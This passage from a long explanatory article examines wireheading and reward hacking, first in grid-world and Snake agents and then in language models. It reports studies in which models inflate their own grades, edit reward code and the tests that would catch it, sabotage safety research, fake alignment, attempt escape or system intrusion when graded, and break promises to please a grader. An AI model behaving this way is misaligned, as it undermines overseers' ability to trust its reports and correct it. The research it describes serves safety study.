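Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random takes about six other steps, on average, before its first press. By then, discounting has reduced the 0.75 by only about 6%, so an agent that has learned nothing already collects most of the reward available from its needs. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of that reward. Each press also fully satisfies the needs, so picking up the key or opening the door soon afterwards earns very little. Without the button, the rewards for the key and the door would have led the agent towards the goal.

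But losing that guidance can't be the whole explanation, because with normalisation on, PPO agents with no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 for agents with needs and a button. So a drive the agent could satisfy by itself was worse than no drive. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal when PPO rescales each batch. Turning normalisation off might have tested this idea, but agents without needs then also failed every run, which left nothing to compare.

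The needs were also less useful than they seem from the 20 out of 20 result. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as those whose needs did, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door. A designer could get the same benefit from two one-off rewards, without building in a need that the agent might reset.

### Charging for the button

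Metoyer then deducted a price from the agent's reward each time it pressed. This experiment used DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation on:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

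With a penalty of 0.1 per button press, the agents learned the task in every run, although more slowly than agents without a button. At this penalty, a random agent wandering for the full 640 steps would press about 91 times and lose about 9 in reward, which is 12 times what it can gain by satisfying its needs. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents pressed about 27 times an episode and lost only 0.27, so an aimless episode still gave them a net gain in reward.

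Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to fail, with about 3 of 20 runs solving the task. No run used a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, and no other setting was tested, so the results don't establish 0.1 as a general threshold. Penalizing tampering also requires the designers to know when it happens. That is easy when tampering is a labelled action in a grid world, but nothing automatically alerts them when a robot covers its lens.

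### How much the experiment supports

The difference between 71 and 2 successes out of 80 is far too large to be chance, and the same pattern appeared in a second task. But both tasks are small, the button was always within reach, and PPO was the only learning method. Apart from normalisation, Metoyer barely changed PPO's settings, and did not change the one that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. That setting could matter a lot, because the failed agents act almost at random. The comparison with the best policy came after the experiments and assumed an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch.

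Metoyer recorded predictions before each round, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were not supported. Several of these concerned a different exploit, a form of reward hacking without tampering, in which agents without a button repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again to relieve the same need. In DoorKey, this became common as needs grew faster, and at one growth rate 18 of 20 agents did it. It didn't help the agents overall, because their other two needs stayed close to their maximum. Metoyer predicted the same behaviour in KeyCorridor, but agents there stopped doing this and solved the task. The prediction about the button held in both tasks, so the unsupported hypotheses mostly weaken the explanations rather than the main result.

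### Snakes on drugs

Wireheading has long been compared to drug use, and Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to create a drug for an artificial agent in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used the game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid and grows by one square whenever it eats a seed. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself, so a longer snake is harder to keep alive. They added a drug that gives k times the reward of a seed but makes the snake grow by u squares.

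The snake starts with a length of 4 on the 8-by-8 grid, so it can grow by 60 squares. A seed pays 20 and adds one square, so filling the board with seeds would earn 60 × 20, or 1,200. If a drug paid six times as much, 120, but added eight squares, it would earn only 15 per square, and filling the board with drugs would earn 900. The drug pays more immediately but uses up space the snake needs to earn later rewards.

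Behzadan and colleagues call a choice addictive if it leads to a worse situation than the alternative but the agent still values it more highly, because of the immediate reward. They derive two conditions for this:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀ and k/u < 1

Here n is the width of the grid, L₀ is the starting length of the snake and γ is the discount rate. The first condition makes the drug's extra reward larger than anything the snake could gain later. The second makes the drug worse than seeds over a full game.

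A problem with the definition is that an agent with accurate values isn't making a mistake by its own standard when it takes the drug, because doing so gives it the highest discounted total. The choice is harmful only by a standard that gives later rewards more weight than the agent does, such as the final score.

The experiment compared three kinds of agent. In the baseline, the drug gave no reward and added no length. In the second version, k was 1.5 and u was 4, and in the third, k was 6 and u was 8. Behzadan and colleagues chose the last pair to satisfy both conditions, but it doesn't satisfy the first one as printed. With γ at 0.9, the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 60. To meet the first condition, the drug would have to give more than 55 times as much reward as a seed. By the second condition, it would also have to add more than 55 squares at once, nearly filling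 the board. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still appear without them, but the experiment doesn't test them.

Both groups with a rewarding drug settled at clearly lower scores than the baseline agents. The drug groups ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant and fell far short of compulsive drug-taking. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy that more exploration could fix. The study builds on Redish's model, but its drug is just a large ordinary reward, which the agent can learn to predict correctly.

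### Disorders as dials

The Snake study was a first step in a larger programme. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018), the same three researchers proposed that engineers model, diagnose and treat failures of AI systems as psychological disorders. They suggested treating an agent either by retraining it in controlled situations, like behavioural therapy, or by adjusting its reward signal from outside, like medication.

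Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, produced seven disorder-like behaviours in PPO agents, each controlled by a single parameter. To model addiction, Prasad placed a tile opposite the goal that gave the same bonus reward on every visit. At the two lowest settings, the agents hardly used the tile. At the two highest, they spent 50% and 76% of their time there, and beyond a threshold they abandoned the goal entirely. Agents that received raw pixels from a simulated 3D world behaved similarly.

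When Prasad removed the bonus and continued training, the agents left the tile completely. Agents with an anxiety-like or trauma-like disorder mostly kept avoiding the feared route after the cause was gone, since they never went back to find out that it was safe. Unlike in people, addiction was one of the easiest disorders to cure in these experiments, probably because the agents' values had been accurate all along. The tile did give a high reward, and once it stopped, further training updated the values. Prasad calls the disorders "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences".

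Another setting rewarded agents for returning to a checkpoint, as a model of compulsive checking. With a constant bonus, agents ignored the checkpoint when the bonus was below a certain threshold and returned to it endlessly when it was above. When Prasad halved the bonus after each return within an episode, agents checked more as the starting bonus increased, but they still finished the task at all but the highest level. Limiting the total reward helped here, though it had not been enough to solve the problem for Metoyer's agents. One likely reason is that walking back to a checkpoint takes effort and doesn't affect the agent's other rewards, whereas the reset button cleared the needs that were guiding the agent.

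### Silence, surprise and overpayment

All three failures involve an agent that gets reward without doing its work, but they differ in ways that matter to a designer:

| | Resetting needs | Noisy television | Drug-like reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gains | Relief from a penalty | Surprise that teaches nothing | A large immediate payment |
| Does the total have a limit? | Yes, the starting drive | No | Only if the world or the designers impose one |
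| What would an ideal agent do? | Press once or twice, then solve the task | Stay, if surprise pays more than the task | Take it, if it pays more after discounting |
| What helped in experiments | A price on each press | Rewarding improvement instead of surprise | Removing the bonus |

Metoyer's result differs from the other two in what an ideal agent would do. A better planner would be more likely to find the television or the drug and stay with it, so the designers have to change the reward. In Metoyer's experiment with the reset button, a better planner would do the task, so improving the learner might be enough. It is therefore risky to use this experiment to predict how more capable agents will behave, because the failure could disappear as agents improve.

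None of the three makes values keep rising as they do in Redish's model. An agent could accurately predict the relief, the surprise and the bonus and still choose them.

The failures would also look different to someone who monitored only the intrinsic reward. An agent at the television gives a visible warning, because its curiosity reward stays high long after the agent should have become familiar with its surroundings. Metoyer's DoorKey agents with the button earned an average of 0.71 to 0.74 per episode from their needs. Agents without the button averaged 0.56 to 0.74 in the settings where all of them solved the task, so a high reward from needs could come from an agent that had opened the door or from one that was still wandering around with the key.

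## What happens when a language model's own grades, confidence or preferences become the target?

The experimenter added the reset button in Metoyer's experiments, but a language model already has comparable features. It can grade its own answer as easily as it can write one, its output probabilities show how certain it is, and it can state which of two things it prefers. Developers have used the grades and probabilities as rewards because neither requires an answer key. Researchers have also searched for inputs that maximize a model's stated preferences.

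### Grading one's own work

Some training methods already have models judge their own output. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and the critiques help produce training data. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting worked out what should happen if the grade a model gave itself also set its reward, and then trained models that way.

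Their theoretical result applies to rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes that one action always brings a reward of 1, whatever the state of the world, and that the agent can take this action at any time. Actions that affect the reward only by doing the task bring at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that tampers on every step then collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most that any policy can earn. If the agent does one step of honest work first, it earns at most r on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Honest work therefore costs it at least 1 − r, whatever the discount rate.

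If a model's expected reward for grading its own summary honestly is 0.2, it can gain 0.8 by writing a grade of 1 instead. Unlike breaking into the reward cabinet, writing a high grade takes no extra time, so even an agent that maximizes only its next reward does better by cheating.

The result predicts that grades will be inflated, but it doesn't predict that answers will be bad. A brilliant summary and gibberish receive the same reward if both are graded 1, so an ideal maximiser would have no reason to prefer either.

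Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so any difference in their results should come from using the grade as the reward.

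The training method was REINFORCE, which here compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the model gives itself 0.9. The update makes that grade more likely, and the average rises to 0.63. A grade of 0.62, previously above average, is now below it, so training starts to discourage it. Each update also makes the answer that came with a high grade more likely, whether or not the answer is good, because the method reinforces the two together. As Turner's account of reward would suggest, grades can climb this way without the model wanting a high grade.

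On summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Across the experiments, the grade in the selfgrade condition exceeded the true score by an average of about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, this gap was still 0.55 for summaries but around zero or negative for the other two tasks.

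The 0.55 may overstate how overconfident the models were. The true score was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good one-sentence summary can share few. A model that gave such a summary 0.75 would look overconfident on this scale. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence, because both used the same scale.

Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and good grades as two sources of reward. But in that condition, only the grade was rewarded. A simpler explanation is that nothing in training pushed Mistral to lose an ability it already had.

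Africa and Ting also warn that even if the grade is separated from the reward, a model that understands how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether developers deploy it. Their experiment doesn't test this, and the small models they trained only had to discover that one number was better than another.

### Rewarding certainty

A reader can at least see a model's grades rise. Certainty rewards use the probabilities behind the words, which readers don't normally see.

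At each point in its answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely and 0 when a single token has all the probability, so a training method can reward certainty by rewarding low entropy. Another measure, called self-certainty, compares the probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

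self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × pᵢ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pᵢ is the probability of token i. The reward for an answer is the average of this quantity over all its positions. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures look like this:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
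| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

Neither entropy nor self-certainty depends on which token is correct. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the certainty rewards all measure how close a model comes to putting all its probability on one token. Entropy can't fall below 0, so a reward for lowering it has a maximum. Self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach 0.

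Rewarding a model for its own confidence can work at first if its confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are hesitant, and that 70% of the confident ones are right but only 40% of the hesitant ones, for an overall accuracy of 55%. Training that replaces hesitant answers with confident ones could raise accuracy towards 70% without anyone checking an answer. But the training also rewards confidence that has nothing to do with the problem, and the model can be more confident in a stock phrase it has learned to repeat than in any real solution.

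*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, a method whose only reward is self-certainty, and compares it with an entropy reward on mathematics problems. After only a few updates with the entropy reward, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced the same character whatever the prompt. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker similarly fills its delusion box with zeros. Intuitor improved accuracy without collapsing, and the paper concludes that self-certainty is the more robust signal.

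Later experiments found collapse with self-certainty as well. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), all three models trained on Intuitor's reward became more accurate early on. But in the reported runs on two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell to zero. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that self-certainty alone led to templates of about 100 tokens, with entropies between 0.03 and 0.17. An entropy of 0.17 matches the bottom row of the table, where one token has 97% of the probability.

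These results count against a claim in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) that Intuitor prevents reward hacking by measuring the certainty of the model in training instead of a frozen copy. *Two is better than one* also measured the current model's certainty, and the model still collapsed. The precaution makes some sense because a frozen judge has fixed weaknesses that training can exploit, but a model rewarded for its own certainty can increase its reward by becoming more certain.

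Entropy rewards can also fail less visibly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, lists overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning as possible later effects. It adds that the outcome depends on the model's entropy before training, so a reward that works for one model may not work for another.

The nearest target on Majha and colleagues' map is the agent's belief, but the language model never has to decide to edit its beliefs. Its probabilities come from its weights, the reward depends on those probabilities, and training changes the weights to increase the reward. Ordinary learning therefore tampers with the model's beliefs, even if the model has no access to its reward program and no plan to change it.

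### When the samples agree

Training can also reward agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Majority votes are useful when mistakes are independent, because independent mistakes tend to differ while correct answers coincide. But the mistakes in one model's samples aren't independent, because the samples share the model's misconceptions.

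Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the model usually forgets a step and answers 15. Ten samples might contain five 15s, three 12s and two 9s, so the 15s win the vote and earn the reward. If every round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, and leaves the balance between the other two unchanged, the model's answers shift as follows:

| Rounds of training | 15 (wrong) | 12 (correct) | 9 (wrong) |
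|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The same ten rounds can help on another problem. If the model starts by giving the correct answer 60% of the time, it ends by giving it 99% of the time. Average accuracy over the two problems rises from 45% to 50%, even though the model has become almost certain of a wrong answer on the first. If three in four problems were like the second, accuracy would rise from about 53% to 74%, which helps explain why the method is attractive.

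In this simple example, voting can at best make the model consistently give, for each problem, the answer it already gave most often. Final accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer was right. In real training, accuracy may be higher or lower, because learning from one problem also changes the model's answers to others.

An error is hard to correct once all the samples agree on it. Training methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for its group then get no signal, because every answer earns 1. A model could also get unanimous votes by answering 7 to every problem, which is the voting equivalent of the repeated character.

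Several methods combine signals to prevent this. *Two is better than one* combines self-certainty with voting among the sampled answers and constrains the updates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes EVOL-RL, which selects answers by majority vote but also rewards novel ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* combines several levels of certainty by voting and updates the model selectively. Such combinations make the simplest forms of collapse less rewarding. But if the model strongly favours the wrong answer, 15, and reaches it confidently by varied routes, the signals can all support it, because none of them compares it with anything outside the model.

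### Inputs that a model prefers to everything else

A model's own grades and confidence become targets when developers train it on them. To target its preferences, researchers have left the model unchanged and optimised its text or image inputs. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calls the most preferred inputs "euphorics".

They first needed a way to measure preference. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains, they placed records of two conversations in a model's context, as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They repeated this for many pairs and 56 models. A statistical model then gave each experience an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. On the usual form of this model, the chance that a language model prefers A to B is

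P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If both spreads are 1, an experience that is ahead by 1 wins 76% of the time and one that is ahead by 3 wins 98% of the time.

Ren and colleagues use "functional wellbeing" to describe the behaviour they measure, without making any claim about consciousness. Other measures only partly agree with it. Models also rated single conversations from 1 to 7, and Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between these ratings and the pairwise choices across 42 models.

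The researchers used reinforcement learning to produce text descriptions that a model would choose in hypothetical comparisons. One lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

Images allow finer control because a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable numbers, and gradient descent can calculate how a tiny change to each would affect the model's preference. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the paper, describes a 500-step run with the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The image began as random noise with a score of about −2, passed the best natural image's score around step 75, and levelled off near +4.5. It still looked like noise to a person, but models described images of this kind as kittens, pandas, smiling faces and gardens. When images were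 ranked together with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images placed above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

### Fooled by a picture, or pleased by it?

The method comes from research on adversarial inputs, which are images altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. A euphoric image could be an adversarial input that targets a preference score. It would then resemble the faked picture that makes the cleaning robot's camera show a clean office.

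Ren and colleagues argue that the images did more than raise the target score, because they optimised only forced choices and other measures changed too. According to the walk-through, the model's self-ratings rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and its open-ended writing became more positive. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed, so the images did not simply confuse it.

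This evidence shows that the image affects more than the model's choice between A and B. But if the noise looks like kittens and gardens to the model, it could write cheerfully and give a high self-rating, just as it might after seeing a real photograph of kittens. The measures would then agree because they all depend on the same mistaken perception. Comparing each euphoric with ordinary photographs that the model describes in the same words could test this. The euphorics score higher than any natural picture, so mistaking them for ordinary kittens may not explain the whole effect.

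Adversarial images that fool one classifier often fool others, but a euphoric image has little or no effect on any model except the one it was made for. It therefore seems to exploit a peculiarity of that model rather than a preference that models share. The lack of transfer makes an attack harder to reuse, though someone who can compute gradients through the target model could still make a new image for it.

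Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose tests for claims of this kind. Several measures should agree, and euphorics do fairly well on this, with the reservation about perception. The state should also predict behaviour outside the setting that induced it. Finally, a model fine-tuned to shift its state should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. This last test is needed because a model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it, which affects any experiment within a conversation. In an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo raised the related doubt that the model may be playing a character and expressing what a helpful assistant would feel.

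### Four doors

In the experiment that most resembles drug use, the model chose repeatedly among four options that looked the same. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to "dysphoric" images, which the researchers had optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, the walk-through gives these figures for how often each model chose the euphoric option:

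| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |

The models had to learn from experience where the euphoric images were, so the result shows that their preference carried over from paired questions to trial and error. But Ren told Gioino that the optimisation used only the question "what do you prefer, A or B", and a learner that prefers one option will naturally go back to it. Those repeated choices alone don't show addiction, any more than choosing chocolate ice cream on 82 visits out of 100 would.

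In another experiment, researchers tested whether models would give something up for a euphoric image. They made unsafe requests while offering a euphoric image as a reward, threatening a dysphoric one, or using a neutral one. Compliance was highest with the euphoric image and lowest with the dysphoric one. Gioino reports this as an increased willingness to comply with requests that the models would normally refuse. According to the walk-through, the differences were mostly below 5 percentage points and usually no more than 10. An increase of 4 points would, for instance, raise compliance from 10 unsafe requests in 100 to 14. Someone who can repeat a request many times could exploit such an increase, but it falls far short of showing that a model would abandon its other priorities for the next image.

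### Does the word "addiction" fit?

In its summary, the Center for AI Safety writes that euphorics cause "addiction-like behavior" and repetitive drug-seeking. Williams thinks they are "more like superstimuli" than drugs. A superstimulus is an exaggerated version of something that normally triggers a response. Euphoric images reach the model through its usual visual input, whereas a drug or an electrode acts directly on the brain's internal signals. Williams's comparison seems to fit better, especially because the models report seeing exaggeratedly pleasant things.

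Gambling offers another comparison because it can become addictive without any drug. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had language models play slot machines and looked for patterns that clinicians associate with pathological gambling. The models took more risks when they could choose the size of their bets and when the researchers asked them to set their own profit goals.

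Larger bets alone can bankrupt a player who has no compulsion to gamble. If a slot machine pays three times the stake on 30% of spins, players lose 10% of what they stake on average. A player with $100 who stakes it all on one spin goes bankrupt 70% of the time. Staking $10 at a time, the same player goes bankrupt within ten spins only by losing all ten, which happens about 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore held the maximum bet equal, and the effect of letting models choose their bets persisted.

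Setting a goal roughly doubled the rate of bankruptcy, a stronger effect than that of an instruction to maximise reward. Models sometimes raised a goal after reaching it, for example from $150 to $200, instead of stopping. This resembles a gambler who can't leave while ahead, but the behaviour depended on how the researchers set up the task, and "addiction-like" is their label for the pattern of choices. The slot machine's payouts were also genuine within the game, as in Redish's model of gambling, so nothing had interfered with the reward signal.

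Lee and colleagues could partly predict these choices from the internal states of open-weight models at the moment of decision, though that evidence is correlational. They also added a direction derived from a model's own betting to its internal activity, which changed how much it wagered. This worked in both open-weight models, more clearly in Gemma-2-9B, but it doesn't show that the models had a lasting urge to bet.

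Compared with the signs of addiction in people and animals, the evidence is patchy:

| Sign | Euphorics | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choice | 61% to 82% of choices, against 25% by chance | More risk-taking with free bets or self-set goals |
| Accepting a cost | Small increase in unsafe compliance | Bankruptcy roughly doubled with self-set goals |
| Escalation | Not reported | Profit goals that moved |
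| Persistence despite punishment | Not reported | Losses, but no separate punishment test reported |
| Tolerance or withdrawal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Seeking that returns after a long break | Not reported | Not reported |

Several of the missing tests would be easy to add to the four-door experiment. Researchers could make the euphoric option progressively harder to get, as in the cocaine experiments with rats, or make the model choose between the images and finishing a task. They could also replace the euphoric images with neutral ones after 50 rounds and count how long the model kept choosing that door. A model that stopped at once, as Prasad's agents left their tile, would have been choosing the door for its images.

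Showing that a model seeks an internal state, and not just a picture, would take a different experiment. Williams proposes giving a model three buttons that act directly on its internal activity, along a direction that researchers think encodes good or bad states. One button would raise the activity, one would lower it, and one would do nothing. If the direction does encode such states, the model should repeat the choice that raised the activity, and should try harder when it starts from a low level. Williams suggests having the model write nothing between choices, because it might otherwise judge its state from the cheerful or gloomy words it had just written.

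## Do language models learn to pursue the grader?

During reinforcement learning, a language model usually gets its reward from an external grader, such as a program that runs tests, another model or a person. The model can earn a good grade by doing the task, or it can work out what the grader is likely to check and aim for that. Researchers call the second approach reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader and chooses actions based on what it predicts the grader will reward.

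### From flattery to tampering

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether small ways of pleasing a grader lead to larger ones. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways. The model was first rewarded for echoing the user's political views, then for flattery. Later it could alter the checklist for its own assignment to make unfinished items appear complete. The last task, which they left out of training, gave the model access to what looked like the code that computed its reward.

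The model changed that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model that had not been trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. The training therefore seems to have caused the tampering, though tampering stayed rare even when the code was visible to the model.

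Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks. It tampered less often afterwards, but it did not stop.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training where cheating worked. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

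After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem. The generalisation was much weaker when the training prompt allowed cheating. The main runs used only tasks that could be gamed, mostly ones the model found hard to solve honestly, so they show what can happen when a model gets much more practice at cheating than ordinary training provides.

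### A model that misbehaves when someone is grading

Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in April 2026 and found problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. The resulting model, which Qi, Wright and colleagues call Hacker-Opus in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tried in simulations to break out of its test environment, attack other computer systems and change its own reward function. Anthropic saw nothing comparable in the same model before this training, or in its released models.

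The company ran the experiment after a series of real incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark. Anthropic had also disclosed cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible cause. Anthropic doesn't treat it as the only one, because its evaluations also contained mistakes, such as telling a model that it had no internet access when it did.

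Hacker-Opus was much less broadly misaligned than the 2025 model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But it would do both if the researchers added a prompt saying that its work would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

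A model that becomes ruthless when it notices signs of grading may be pursuing the grader's approval, or it may merely have learned to respond to those signs with ruthless behavior. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change what the grader rewards, because both kinds of model would respond to the grader's presence.

### Why the two motives look alike

Suppose a user asks for a program and the grader runs tests on it. One model's goal is to write a program that works, and another's is to pass the tests. If the tests are good, both models write a working program and receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either goal.

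Developers usually correct a learner that has picked up the wrong goal by training it on cases where the wrong goal and the intended one require different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin during training would expose that mistake. This method may not work for reward-seeking, because the grader's approval changes with whatever the developers decide to reward, so a model that predicts the grader correctly always gets full marks.

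Some models mention a grader in their written reasoning. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out this kind of reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through training mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%.

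Counting such remarks isn't a reliable measurement, though, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

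Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because capable models suspect they are being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. An experimenter who saw only its answer would have counted it as loyal to users.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, changed what the model believed before the test began. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that trains a model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what graders or other parties prefer but not how AI models behave, because the model might have imitated any behaviour they described.

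Many of the claims concerned trivial matters of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a comprehension, which is a compact expression, or with a longer loop, and neither is generally the right choice. If a model uses more comprehensions after reading that the grader rewards them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. The second possibility was a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

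The solution was to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

If both copies write comprehensions 60% of the time, the gap is 0, and the beliefs didn't shift the model towards either the grader or users. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users would have a negative gap. Both copies read the same number of documents about comprehensions, so mere exposure to the topic can't explain the gap.

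The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time, and the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which started from one that already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the check did not fully succeed.

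### What changed as o3 trained

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3 or any other finished product.

The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairings of four parties, and two directions of conflict. The fourth party was a fictional European law, which they expected the model to care about least. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

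The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little or not at all. This is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, because that should have increased all the gaps.

The rise was large and nearly steady on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on ordinary agentic programming, where the model works through a problem in several steps, and on programming mixed with a moral dilemma. Some pairings there showed no clear rise. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or they may recall the documents less often.

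### Keeping a promise when the grader cares

The choice between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

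| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

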